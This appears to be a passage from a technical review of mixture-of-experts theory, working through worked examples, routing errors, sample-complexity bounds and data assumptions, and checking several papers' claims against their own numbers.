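Suppose there are four equally likely blocks of one coordinate each, and the signal variance, noise variance and coefficients are all 1. The mixture's risk is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ and the dense model's is $1/(0.25+1) = 0.8$. A model that always predicts zero would have a risk of 1.

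We can check these numbers. The best expert multiplies its noisy coordinate by 0.5. Losing half of the signal adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to its risk, and the remaining noise adds another 0.25. If the dense model used 0.5 for all four coordinates, it would let through four times as much noise and have a risk of 1.25. Its best coefficient is therefore only 0.2, with lost signal adding $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the risk and noise adding $4\times 0.2^2 = 0.16$.

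| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Mixture | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.976 |

Without noise, both models have zero risk. The dense model is a single linear model, but it can represent the noiseless rule exactly by using the true coefficients for every block, because the unused blocks contribute nothing. With very strong noise, neither model can do much better than predicting zero. The mixture's advantage is therefore greatest at intermediate noise levels, and it comes from ignoring noise.

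### When the router is wrong

The theorem assumes correct routing. Sun and colleagues justify this assumption with a second theorem, which shows that a classifier trained on examples labelled with their blocks approaches the best possible accuracy. But the best possible router can still make many mistakes if noise hides the active block.

This happens in the example with four single coordinates. The best router picks the coordinate with the largest absolute value, and a numerical calculation shows that it is right only about 39% of the time. With the experts from the theorem, this router gives a risk of about 1, no better than always predicting zero. If we choose the experts' coefficients again to allow for the router's mistakes, the risk falls to about 0.8, the same as for the dense model.

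Larger blocks make correct routing realistic. With 100 coordinates per block and the same signal and noise variances in each coordinate, the best router is right more than 99% of the time. If each $\beta_j$ has length 1, the risks under correct routing are still 0.5 and 0.8. But a nonlinear dense network could also detect which block is active and suppress the others. The theorem compares a linear model with a routed one, which is nonlinear as a whole, so some of the advantage may come from nonlinearity.

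The router also needs parameters. In Sun and colleagues' theorem, it estimates a covariance matrix for each block. For four blocks of 100 coordinates, these matrices have 20,200 distinct entries, compared with 400 coefficients in the experts. The two models are therefore equal in size only if we leave out the router.

A disturbance in the wrong block can harm the mixture more than the dense model. Suppose an example uses block 1, but a signal twice as strong as normal appears in block 2, and the router picks expert 2. With single coordinates and unit noise, the mixture's risk is 2.25, because it leaves out the relevant signal and adds an irrelevant one, while the dense model's risk is 0.96. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a dense model may handle such disturbances better.

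Even with correct routing, the dense model can be more robust if the test noise is stronger than the training noise. In the same example, with test noise of variance $s$, the mixture's risk is $0.25+0.25s$ and the dense model's is $0.64+0.16s$. The dense model has the lower risk when $s$ exceeds about 4.3, because training on noisy data has made its coefficients small.

Sun and colleagues state that the mixture outperforms the dense network under stronger test noise if the signal variance is more than four times the training noise. But for $M$ equally likely single-coordinate blocks, the calculation shows that the signal variance must be at least $\sqrt M$ times the training noise for the mixture to stay ahead however strong the test noise becomes. A ratio of four is therefore enough for 16 blocks, but the required ratio rises to ten for 100 blocks.

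### Tests with noisy activations and images

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on real activations from T5-small, a small language model. They froze the model and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on its internal activations. They compared a mixture of linear probes with three dense linear probes, each with a different penalty on its weights. The table shows how many percentage points of performance each probe lost when they added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the test activations.

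| Task | Best dense probe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 10.25 | 7.67 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 9.31 | 7.98 |
| AG News (topic) | 3.92 | 7.75 |

The mixture lost less accuracy on three of the four tasks. For AG News, the paper's appendix contradicts this table. At the same noise level, it reports a loss of 31.7 points for one of the dense probes and 25.8 to 26.9 for the mixtures, so the mixtures lose less than that dense probe. All of these losses are several times larger than those in the table. Losses are an incomplete measure of quality, because a probe that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose.

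Unlike the models in Theorem 4.2, the probes were trained on clean activations. In the linear example, clean training would give both models coefficients of 1. Test noise of variance 1 would then add 1 to the mixture's error and 4 to the dense model's, so the theory still predicts a lower error for the mixture in this setting.

Sun and colleagues ran a larger test on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added corruptions. They compared a dense vision transformer, ViT-L/16, with the mixture V-MoE-B/16 under increasing Gaussian noise.

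| Noise | ViT-L/16 | V-MoE-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.33% | 84.82% |
| Severity 1 | 80.65% | 82.35% |
| Severity 3 | 74.19% | 77.91% |
| Severity 5 | 46.57% | 59.65% |

The mixture's 13-point lead at severity 5 is large, but the two models had different training recipes and image sizes. The mixture processed images of 384×384 pixels and the dense network images of 224×224. With 16×16-pixel patches, the mixture had 576 patches per image and the dense network 196, which could help the mixture average out noise. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to routing rather than total capacity because the mixture had 114 million active parameters and the dense network 307 million. But they don't report the mixture's total parameter count, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of total capacity.

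Their controlled experiments are closer to the theory. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on synthetic data with a block structure and, for the mixture, routed each input to the correct expert. With noisy inputs, the mixture was 1.3 to 2.5 points more accurate than the dense network in each of four runs. In another test, they gradually added overlapping signals to all the blocks. The dense linear classifier's accuracy fell from 60.6% to 56.6% and the mixture's from 70.3% to 65.7%, again with perfect routing, so the mixture's advantage doesn't require exactly separate blocks.

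The language models with five experts per layer had to learn their routing. After about 5,000 steps of training from scratch, the mixture had needed fewer examples than the dense model to reach a given validation loss. This supports a benefit at equal total size, but it doesn't show that noise filtering is the cause.

### Fewer active experts, but not fewer examples

Sun and colleagues also conjecture that a mixture needs fewer training examples than a dense model of equal size. They simulated 100 single-coordinate blocks and measured excess risk, which is a model's risk minus the lowest risk it could reach with unlimited data. They report a lower excess risk for the mixture, but the curves they fitted to four runs show a higher one. In one run, the fitted excess risk was about $2{,}670/n^2$ for the dense model and $3{,}940/n^2 + 13.8/n$ for the mixture, where $n$ is the number of examples.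 The mixture could still have a much lower total risk, because with the simulation's signal variance of 8, noise variance of 1 and coefficients of 1, the theorem gives minimum risks of 0.89 for the mixture and 7.4 for the dense model.

*Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo, 2026) examined whether a mixture needs fewer examples when it runs fewer experts. It compared mixtures that run only a few of their experts with mixtures that run all of them. The paper calls the latter "dense", but they are still mixtures, not single networks.

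Let each of $M$ experts have $D_e$ parameters and let the router have $D_r$. The target is an unknown function plus random noise in the labels. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if training finds the best least-squares fit, the estimation error is at most of order

$$\frac{M D_e + D_r}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With a linear softmax router, the bound has the same order whether all the experts run on each input or only a few. A mixture with 64 experts, two of them active, does the computation of two experts but may need enough examples to train 64.

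For linear experts, a matching lower bound of order $MD_e/n$ holds for any training method. In the worst case, the inputs form $M$ groups and each group needs its own expert. Each expert then has $D_e$ unknown parameters and only $n/M$ examples, so its error is of order $D_e/(n/M) = MD_e/n$. Running only one expert at a time can't reduce this error, because every expert still has to learn its own rule.

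The upper bound for sparse routing also requires a limit on the router's complexity. Suppose two experts always output $+1$ and $-1$, and the router gives the first the weight $\frac12+\frac{\theta^2}{4}\sin(x/\theta)$ and the second the rest. If both experts run, the output is $\frac{\theta^2}{2}\sin(x/\theta)$, which becomes negligible for small $\theta$. If only the expert with the larger weight runs, the output jumps between $+1$ and $-1$ increasingly often as $\theta$ shrinks. No fixed number of examples is enough to learn all such functions. Linear routers can't oscillate like this.

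Ghosh and colleagues tested the rate by training mixtures of four experts to imitate a fixed transformer. The estimated excess error fell on average like $n^{-1.00}$ when all four experts ran and like $n^{-0.83}$ when two did. They didn't vary the number of experts in the mixture, so they didn't test the dependence on $M$.

These bounds don't conflict with Theorem 4.2. Ghosh and colleagues measure how quickly a mixture approaches its best possible predictor, whereas Sun and colleagues compare the best predictors of two models when noise corrupts the inputs. If we divide a linear model's $D$ coefficients among $M$ experts, the mixture still has $D$ coefficients, so the worst-case rate suggests no saving in examples, even if the mixture's best possible risk is much lower.

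### Prediction and the recovery of individual experts

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* that running fewer experts can help with a different task, recovering the individual experts that generated the data. They assume that the number of experts is known and that each output comes from one active expert, chosen at random with the router's weights as probabilities, plus Gaussian noise of known variance.

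Two similar experts are hard to recover if both are active on the same inputs. Suppose one expert predicts 0 and the other predicts 0.1, each output is equally likely to come from either, and the noise has variance 1. The outputs then have mean 0.05 and variance 1.0025. If both experts predicted 0.05, the mean would be the same and the variance would be 1. An estimate can therefore match the distribution of the outputs very closely while getting both experts wrong.

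Let $\Delta$ be the average absolute difference between the two most similar experts. When $a \ge 2$ experts are active, the bound on the error of the recovered experts contains the factor $\Delta^{-(2a-2)}$, which becomes $\Delta^{-(2M-2)}$ when all $M$ are active. For eight experts and $\Delta = 0.5$, the factor is $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ when all are active and $2^2 = 4$ when two are. With one active expert the factor disappears, and the function selected at each input can be learned at a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, even if some experts are identical.

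The smaller factor applies only to parts of the input space that the router uses often enough, and other constants in the bound can worsen as those parts shrink. Nguyen and colleagues don't give matching lower bounds, so the true difficulty may depend less on $\Delta$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that sparse routing recovers each expert over the whole input space, since an expert produces no data where it isn't active.

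This result is compatible with that of Ghosh and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues' bound for the distribution of the outputs, as opposed to the individual experts, still grows with the total number of experts. Neither paper compares a mixture with a single dense network.

### Equal budgets in practice

*Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, which found that experts specialised in particular classes, compared mixtures with a dense network of equal size. All its CIFAR-10 models had 11.44 million parameters and shared a ResNet-18 design up to the final classifier. The dense classifier had 512 hidden units, and each mixture had eight experts with 64 each. All the models fitted the training data perfectly.

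| Final classifier | Validation accuracy | Time per batch on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 87.86% | 9.14 ms |
| Mixture, all experts active | 88.24% | 9.29 ms |
| Mixture, two experts active | 88.16% | 13.86 ms |

The accuracies are single values without a measure of spread. Even with 10,000 validation images, the standard error of an accuracy near 88% would be about 0.3 points, so the differences could be due to chance. The final classifier probably held only about 2% of each model's weights, which limited how differently the mixtures could behave. Chen and colleagues' mixtures also didn't improve on single networks for ordinary CIFAR-10. The result doesn't contradict the feature-noise theorem, because the images had no added noise and ten familiar classes may not need separate rules.

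Language models show a clearer advantage at equal total size, but the advantage depends on the amount of data. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared mixtures and dense models with the same total parameters, about 2 billion or 7 billion, and the same training compute. Mixtures did best with about 20% of their parameters active. At 2 billion parameters, such a mixture had a slightly lower validation error than the dense model (by 0.0064 bits per character), but it trained on 4.6 times as much text because each token required less computation.

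To make the data equal too, Li and colleagues trained the mixtures on the dense model's text several times. The mixtures still had a lower validation error, but some of their other abilities were weaker. On 12 of 16 benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter mixture trained on fresh text outperformed a dense model trained with nearly twice as much compute. With repeated text, it did so on only four. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the mixture scored 32.9% with fresh text and 24.6% with repeated text, while the dense model scored 31.3%.

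*Slicing and Dicing* matched active parameters instead, which lets the mixture have more weights in total. With 10 million active parameters, mixtures with up to 15 million total parameters did worse than dense models when trained on 200 million tokens, but better when trained on 4 billion. The bound of Ghosh and colleagues suggests something similar, because the extra experts need examples of their own even though they add little computation per token.

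## What the theories assume about data

Each theory describes data that researchers designed, so its relevance to photographs or text depends on how closely those resemble the designed data. All the theories assume that a few pieces of an input indicate the label and the rest is noise, but they differ on most of the details.

The table compares the one-signal theory of Cao and colleagues, its ReLU version by Kou and colleagues, the multi-view theory of Allen-Zhu and Li, the clustered-data theory of Chen and colleagues, the patch-routing theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, and the linear feature-noise model of Sun and colleagues, which has no patches. Here $d$ is the dimension of a patch, $n$ the number of training examples, $R$ the number of filters per class and $k$ the number of classes. The conditions on dimension omit constant and logarithmic factors.

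| Assumption | One signal | ReLU version | Multi-view | Clusters | Patch routing | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the signal sits | one of two patches | one of two patches | a few of $k^2$ patches | one patch, with the marker in another | one patch of many | one block of coordinates |
| Angles | noise perpendicular to the signal | noise can overlap the signal | all features perpendicular | all features and markers perpendicular | any angle between features, unless equal or opposite | separate blocks |
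| Noise | Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian, plus weaker features of other classes | Gaussian, plus a feature of another cluster that can be as strong as the signal | groups of similar vectors | Gaussian on every coordinate |
| Dimension and examples | $d \gtrsim R^4n^4$ for $q=3$ | $d \gtrsim n^2$ | $d$ a large power of $k$ | $n \gtrsim d$ | required $n$ doesn't depend on $d$ | unlimited data |
| Wrong labels | none | a small share | none | none | none | none |
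| Activation | $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$ | ReLU | smoothed ReLU | cubic | ReLU | linear |
| Trained weights | filters | filters | filters | filters and router | filters and router | coefficients, with correct routing assumed |

Only Kou and colleagues allow wrong labels, although Cao and colleagues remark that flipping some labels in their own data wouldn't change their main message. None of the patch theories trains the output weights.

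### Why the features are perpendicular

Perpendicular vectors make it possible to track each coefficient separately in a proof. In the data of Cao and colleagues, the noise has no component along the signal $\mu$, so memorising noise never changes a filter's response to the signal patch. Kou and colleagues drop this assumption, so a noise patch has a component of typical size $\sigma_p$ along the signal, and this component can point towards the wrong class. Their theorem therefore requires $\|\mu\|$ to exceed $\sigma_p$ by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. This condition is mild because the whole noise patch has a length of about $\sigma_p\sqrt d$.

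Overlap is a bigger problem for the multi-view theory. If the headlight and wheel directions have a cosine of 0.3, a filter that has grown to length 1 along the headlight direction also responds to wheels, with strength 0.3. The network then gives some score to a car that shows only wheels, even though no filter has learned wheels, so features no longer divide cleanly into learned and missing.

Allen-Zhu and Li say that their proof extends easily to "incoherent" features, meaning nearly perpendicular ones. Even this condition is hard to meet in small patches. Their example first-layer patch has 48 numbers, so at most 48 directions can be perpendicular, but 100 classes with two features each need 200. Two random directions in 48 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.14. Their example second-layer patch has 1,024 numbers, which is enough for 200 perpendicular directions, and the typical cosine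 between random directions is only 0.03.

Chowdhury and colleagues allow the two classes' features to have almost any cosine $c$, but the number of examples in their bound grows with the sixth power of $\delta = 1/(1-\max(c^2,r^2))$, where $r$ limits the overlap between features and noise. If $r$ is small, a cosine of 0.5 multiplies the bound by about 5.6, and a cosine of 0.9 by about 21,000. A cosine of $-0.9$ increases the bound by the same factor as 0.9 because the formula squares $c$, although opposite features should be easy to tell apart. The bound is infinite at $c=-1$, which is the cosine in the data of Cao and colleagues, where the signal patches of the two classes are $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The patch-routing theory therefore doesn't contain the simplest model as a special case.

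Its assumption about noise is also restrictive. The noise patches need not be Gaussian, but each group of similar patches must fit into a ball with a diameter of order $\sqrt{1-r^2}/(S\sqrt d)$, where $S$ is the number of groups. For eight kinds of handwritten digit, with 784 pixels per patch and patches of length 1, this diameter is about 0.0045, ignoring constant factors. Two people's handwritten 3s differ by far more than that. We could split each digit into tighter groups, but the number of examples in the bound grows like $S^{12}$, so doubling the number of groups multiplies it by 4,096.

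Chowdhury and colleagues also contrast their data with Chen and colleagues' data, which they call linearly separable. This can't be right when signal and feature noise are equally strong, because the argument with four inputs also rules out linear classifiers, even those with different weights for each patch position.

### Why memorisation needs so many dimensions

A gradient step adds a multiple of every training example's noise patch to a filter. The multiple of example $i$'s noise patch, $\xi_i$, changes the filter's response to $\xi_i$ by an amount proportional to $\|\xi_i\|^2 \approx \sigma_p^2 d$. Each of the other noise patches changes that response in proportion to its inner product with $\xi_i$, which typically has size $\sigma_p^2\sqrt d$. If the other patches' contributions all have the same sign, they add up to about $n\sigma_p^2\sqrt d$, and the filter can still memorise example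 $i$ cleanly if $d$ is larger than $n^2$. This is the condition of Kou and colleagues, up to constants and logarithms. If the signs are random, the contributions add up to only about $\sigma_p^2\sqrt{nd}$, and $d$ larger than $n$ is enough.

Cao and colleagues need a much larger dimension because of their starting weights. These have to be small, so that one coefficient can pull far ahead of the other, but large enough for the random response to a noise patch to exceed the disturbance from the other examples. For $q=3$ and noise longer than the signal, the two requirements are roughly

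$$\frac{n}{\sqrt d} \;\le\; \sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt d \;\le\; \frac{1}{R^2 n}.$$

A starting scale $\sigma_0$ can satisfy both limits only if $d \ge R^4n^4$. With 10 filters per class and 100 examples, $d$ must be at least $10^{12}$, and at that dimension both limits equal $10^{-4}$.

The dimension that the condition requires also depends on the activation's exponent $q$. For the same network and data, it is about $10^{10}$ if $q=4$ and about $10^{20}$ if $q=2.5$, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 2. Memorisation itself requires far fewer dimensions than the proof does. Huang and colleagues, who used the squared ReLU, saw a network memorise 200 examples with only 2,000 dimensions.

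### More examples than dimensions

The theorem of Chen and colleagues on mixtures of experts instead requires the number of examples to be at least proportional to the dimension. Their simulations used 16,000 examples in 50 dimensions. By the rough calculation with random signs, a noise patch's own contribution is then only $\sqrt{d/n} \approx 0.06$ times the disturbance from the other noise patches, so most of the noise a filter picks up averages out.

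In this theorem, the mixture therefore reaches zero training error by learning the right rule, not by memorising in the sense of Cao and colleagues. The one-signal theory predicts whether a network with scarce data learns the signal or memorises the noise, while the clustered theory assumes plentiful data and predicts whether a router can find the clusters. Neither covers a mixture with so few examples that its experts could memorise them. Memorisation also plays no part in the patch-routing theory, because the proof uses each training example only once.

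Common image datasets look more like the clustered case. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while a small patch contains only 48 numbers and a whole image 3,072. A patch would need about 2.5 billion numbers to meet the condition of Kou and colleagues. Yet real networks can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly even with random labels, so they must be able to memorise without nearly perpendicular patches of raw pixels. The wide cubic network in the simulations of Chen and colleagues probably memorised noise too, although the examples far outnumbered the dimensions.

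### Fewer dimensions and uneven noise

The number of dimensions is a good measure of how close independent noise vectors are to orthogonal only if the noise has the same variance in every dimension. For noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the typical cosine between two independent noise vectors is $\|\Sigma\|_F/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances and $\|\Sigma\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Sigma$. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) proves that, for linear classifiers, the inverse of this cosine takes the place of the dimension. With equal variances in 10,000 directions, the inverse is 100. If 100 of those directions share nearly all the variance equally, it falls to about 10.

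This widens the gap between theory and photographs, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a few directions carry much of the variance. Other assumptions matter less. According to the same paper, the noise can be non-Gaussian if its moments meet mild conditions, and the vectors can have different lengths.

Park and colleagues proved benign overfitting in a fixed dimension, where a growing number of noise vectors can't stay nearly perpendicular. Their network memorises differently, using some neurons that start out responding only to inputs in a small cap of the sphere on which the data lie. The caps are smaller for larger training sets. After training, the network behaves like a smooth regression function plus narrow spikes that fit the smooth part's errors at the training points. New inputs rarely land on a spike, so the memorised errors do little harm. The model has no patches,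 and the proof relates the network to a kernel method, so the result doesn't extend the account of how filters learn features.

### Noise that depends on the class

In all six theories in the table, Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every class or block. Real backgrounds differ between classes, since cars tend to appear on roads and cats on sofas. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) keeps the two patches and the ReLU network of Kou and colleagues but gives each class $k$ its own noise, $\xi = A_k\zeta$. The entries of $\zeta$ are independent random numbers with variance 1, and the matrix $A_k$ determines the directions in which the noise of class $k$ varies. The noise remains perpendicular to the features.

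Let $n_k$ be the number of training examples in class $k$. Besides a condition on the SNR like that of Kou and colleagues, the theorem contains a second quantity, the noise correlation ratio

$$\Gamma_{k,j} = \frac{n_k\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{n_j\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2}.$$

The ratio compares how strongly noise from class $k$ resembles other noise from the same class with how strongly it resembles noise from class $j$. Suppose two classes have the same number of examples, and each has noise of variance 1 in 1,000 directions. The ratio is 1 if the classes share all 1,000 directions and 10 if they share only 100.

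When the ratio is high, the noise that a network memorised from training cars resembles the noise in new pictures of cars more than the noise in pictures of cats. Memorising it then helps. For certain inputs, which the paper calls long-tailed, the error on class $k$ is at most

$$\sum_{j\ne k}\exp(-c\,L^2\,\Gamma_{k,j})$$

for some constant $c$, even if the signal is too weak to be useful. If the SNR and the noise correlation ratio are both low, the error stays above a constant, as in the earlier theory.

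$L$ measures how strongly the filters of an input's true class respond to its noise, compared with the usual response. This definition depends on the trained network and selects inputs whose noise already favours the right class, so memorised noise helps with those inputs, as expected. The theorem adds a condition under which the filters of the other classes don't respond just as strongly.

Since $n_j$ is in the denominator, more examples of one class can hurt another. Suppose the exponent $cL^2\Gamma_{k,j}$ is 5, which gives an error bound of 0.7%. If class $j$ becomes ten times larger, the exponent falls to 0.5 and the bound rises to 61%. The filters for class $j$ have then memorised much more noise, and they also respond to the noise of class $k$. Xu and Chen connect this with an earlier finding that discarding some examples of a majority group can reduce the errors on a minority. An increase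 in an upper bound doesn't prove that the error increases, but the mechanism is plausible.

The experiments testing the theory used synthetic data with five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class. At high noise correlation ratios, accuracy was nearly perfect even when the feature had almost no strength. The ratio was raised by increasing one eigenvalue of each $A_k$ and leaving the other nonzero ones at 0.5. If the enlarged directions of different classes are perpendicular, a ratio of 1,400, the highest tested, requires a variance of about 800 in one direction and 0.25 in each of the others. Noise like that amounts to a second feature with a random sign, so it's not surprising that a network can classify with it. The network also had only 100 neurons, whereas the theorem requires at least ten filters for every training example.

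For real images, Xu and Chen scored each training example by how much it contributes to $\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2$, which they estimated from the covariance of the images in that example's class. High-scoring images were atypical, such as scrawled digits. Removing them from MNIST or CIFAR-10 reduced test accuracy much more than removing the same number of low-scoring images. The theory predicts this, but so would almost any theory in which a network learns more from unusual examples than from repetitive ones. Xu and Chen also computed the covariance from whole images, so the scores can't separate variation in the noise from variation in the features.

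### Adding up evidence from patches

The network in the patch theories can only add up scores from separate patches, but a practical network with much the same restriction can still recognise objects well. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a variant of the ResNet-50 that classifies an image from its small local features and ignores where they are. With features from squares of 33×33 pixels, the correct class was among BagNet's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With squares of 17×17 pixels, it still matched AlexNet, an early deep network.

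For many photographs, adding up local evidence is enough to narrow the answer to a few classes. Brendel and Bethge also suggest that later deep networks improved on older methods of this kind mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy.

This result supports the patch theories' choice of network and limits where the clustered theory applies. If most ImageNet pictures contained features of other classes as strong as the signal, and only a marker elsewhere in the image could tell the two apart, BagNets would do badly. Ordinary object recognition is apparently not much like that, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that mixtures gave no improvement on standard CIFAR-10.

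The BagNet results don't support the finer details of the data models. A 33×33 square contains 3,267 numbers, more than an entire CIFAR-10 image, and a deep network processes each square. A whole wheel or face can fit inside one, so the evidence is local only relative to a large photograph. The results are also no evidence that exactly one patch carries the signal, or that the remaining patches are irrelevant. Allen-Zhu and Li's tests with split channels and Gaussian inputs provide some separate support for the multi-view assumption.

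### What experts in vision mixtures respond to

In the clustered theory, the router recognises a marker, and each expert responds to the label feature of one cluster. To learn what the experts in a real mixture do, researchers usually look at which inputs the router sends them. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, also measured the experts' responses.

They trained convolutional mixtures of 4, 8 or 16 experts on 100,000 unlabelled photographs, with two experts active for each image. The training objective favoured similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures, so it did not use object classes. After training, they bypassed the router, passed every test image through every expert and measured the length of each output. The test images included one picture for each of 1,854 kinds of object. Earlier research had scored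 these objects on 66 properties, such as "animal-related" or "metallic", derived from 4.7 million human judgements of similarity.

Judging by the images routed to them, the experts seemed to specialise in kinds of object, above all in either animate or inanimate things. Their own responses matched these categories less neatly. One expert seemed to prefer deer, but a wider range of images showed that it responded to grainy, finely detailed texture. In the mixture of four, one expert received mostly images related to animals, earth and food, but responded most strongly to fine-grained and spiky, repetitive patterns. No expert's response strength was linearly related to its router score.

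In Chen and colleagues' theory, the router and experts learn perpendicular directions, so we'd expect routing and response to differ. But each expert in the theory responds mainly to a single feature, whereas the real experts responded to mixtures of shape, colour and texture. All 66 properties together explained only 13 to 20% of the variation in response strength, compared with 42 to 54% of the variation in the router's scores, so the strongest properties describe an expert very incompletely.

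The experts' internal representations also fell into two broad groups, roughly animate and inanimate, and this division predominated across ten random seeds and all three numbers of experts. This resembles the clustered theory, in which the starting weights determine which expert takes which cluster, but the clusters come from the data. The comparison is loose because these mixtures learned without labels, shared their first three blocks of layers and were penalised for using experts unequally. Tangtartharakul and Storrs also kept the total number of weights constant as they added experts, and warn that larger industrial mixtures may develop differently.

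### Features made of other features, and text

In the data models, a feature is a fixed direction present in the input before training starts. But in a deep network, the feature "wheel" depends on features for curves and edges, which the earlier layers have to learn first. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that their patches can also stand for the output of an earlier layer, and Chowdhury and colleagues say their analysis covers a routing layer late in a network if that layer's inputs fit the data model. These extensions work if the earlier layers stay fixed. If they train at the same time, the feature directions change while the filters are learning them, and an early layer might never produce a feature that a later one could use. Cao and colleagues leave deep convolutional networks to future work.

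Training both layers of a two-layer network would change the growth laws. Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, would let one patch's contribution depend on another, so a single expert could get below the minimum error of 1/8 on the clustered data. Chen and colleagues name transformers and natural language as the next cases to study.

Text fits the patch model badly for two reasons. First, word order matters, but a sum-over-patches network that receives one word per patch gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Second, the noise is different. Each image in the models has its own random noise patch, which is easy to memorise because it occurs in no other example. Texts draw on a limited vocabulary, so most of the words in a text also occur in many others. Unless a text contains a very rare word, only its combination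 of words is unique, and a network that scores each word separately can't respond to a combination.
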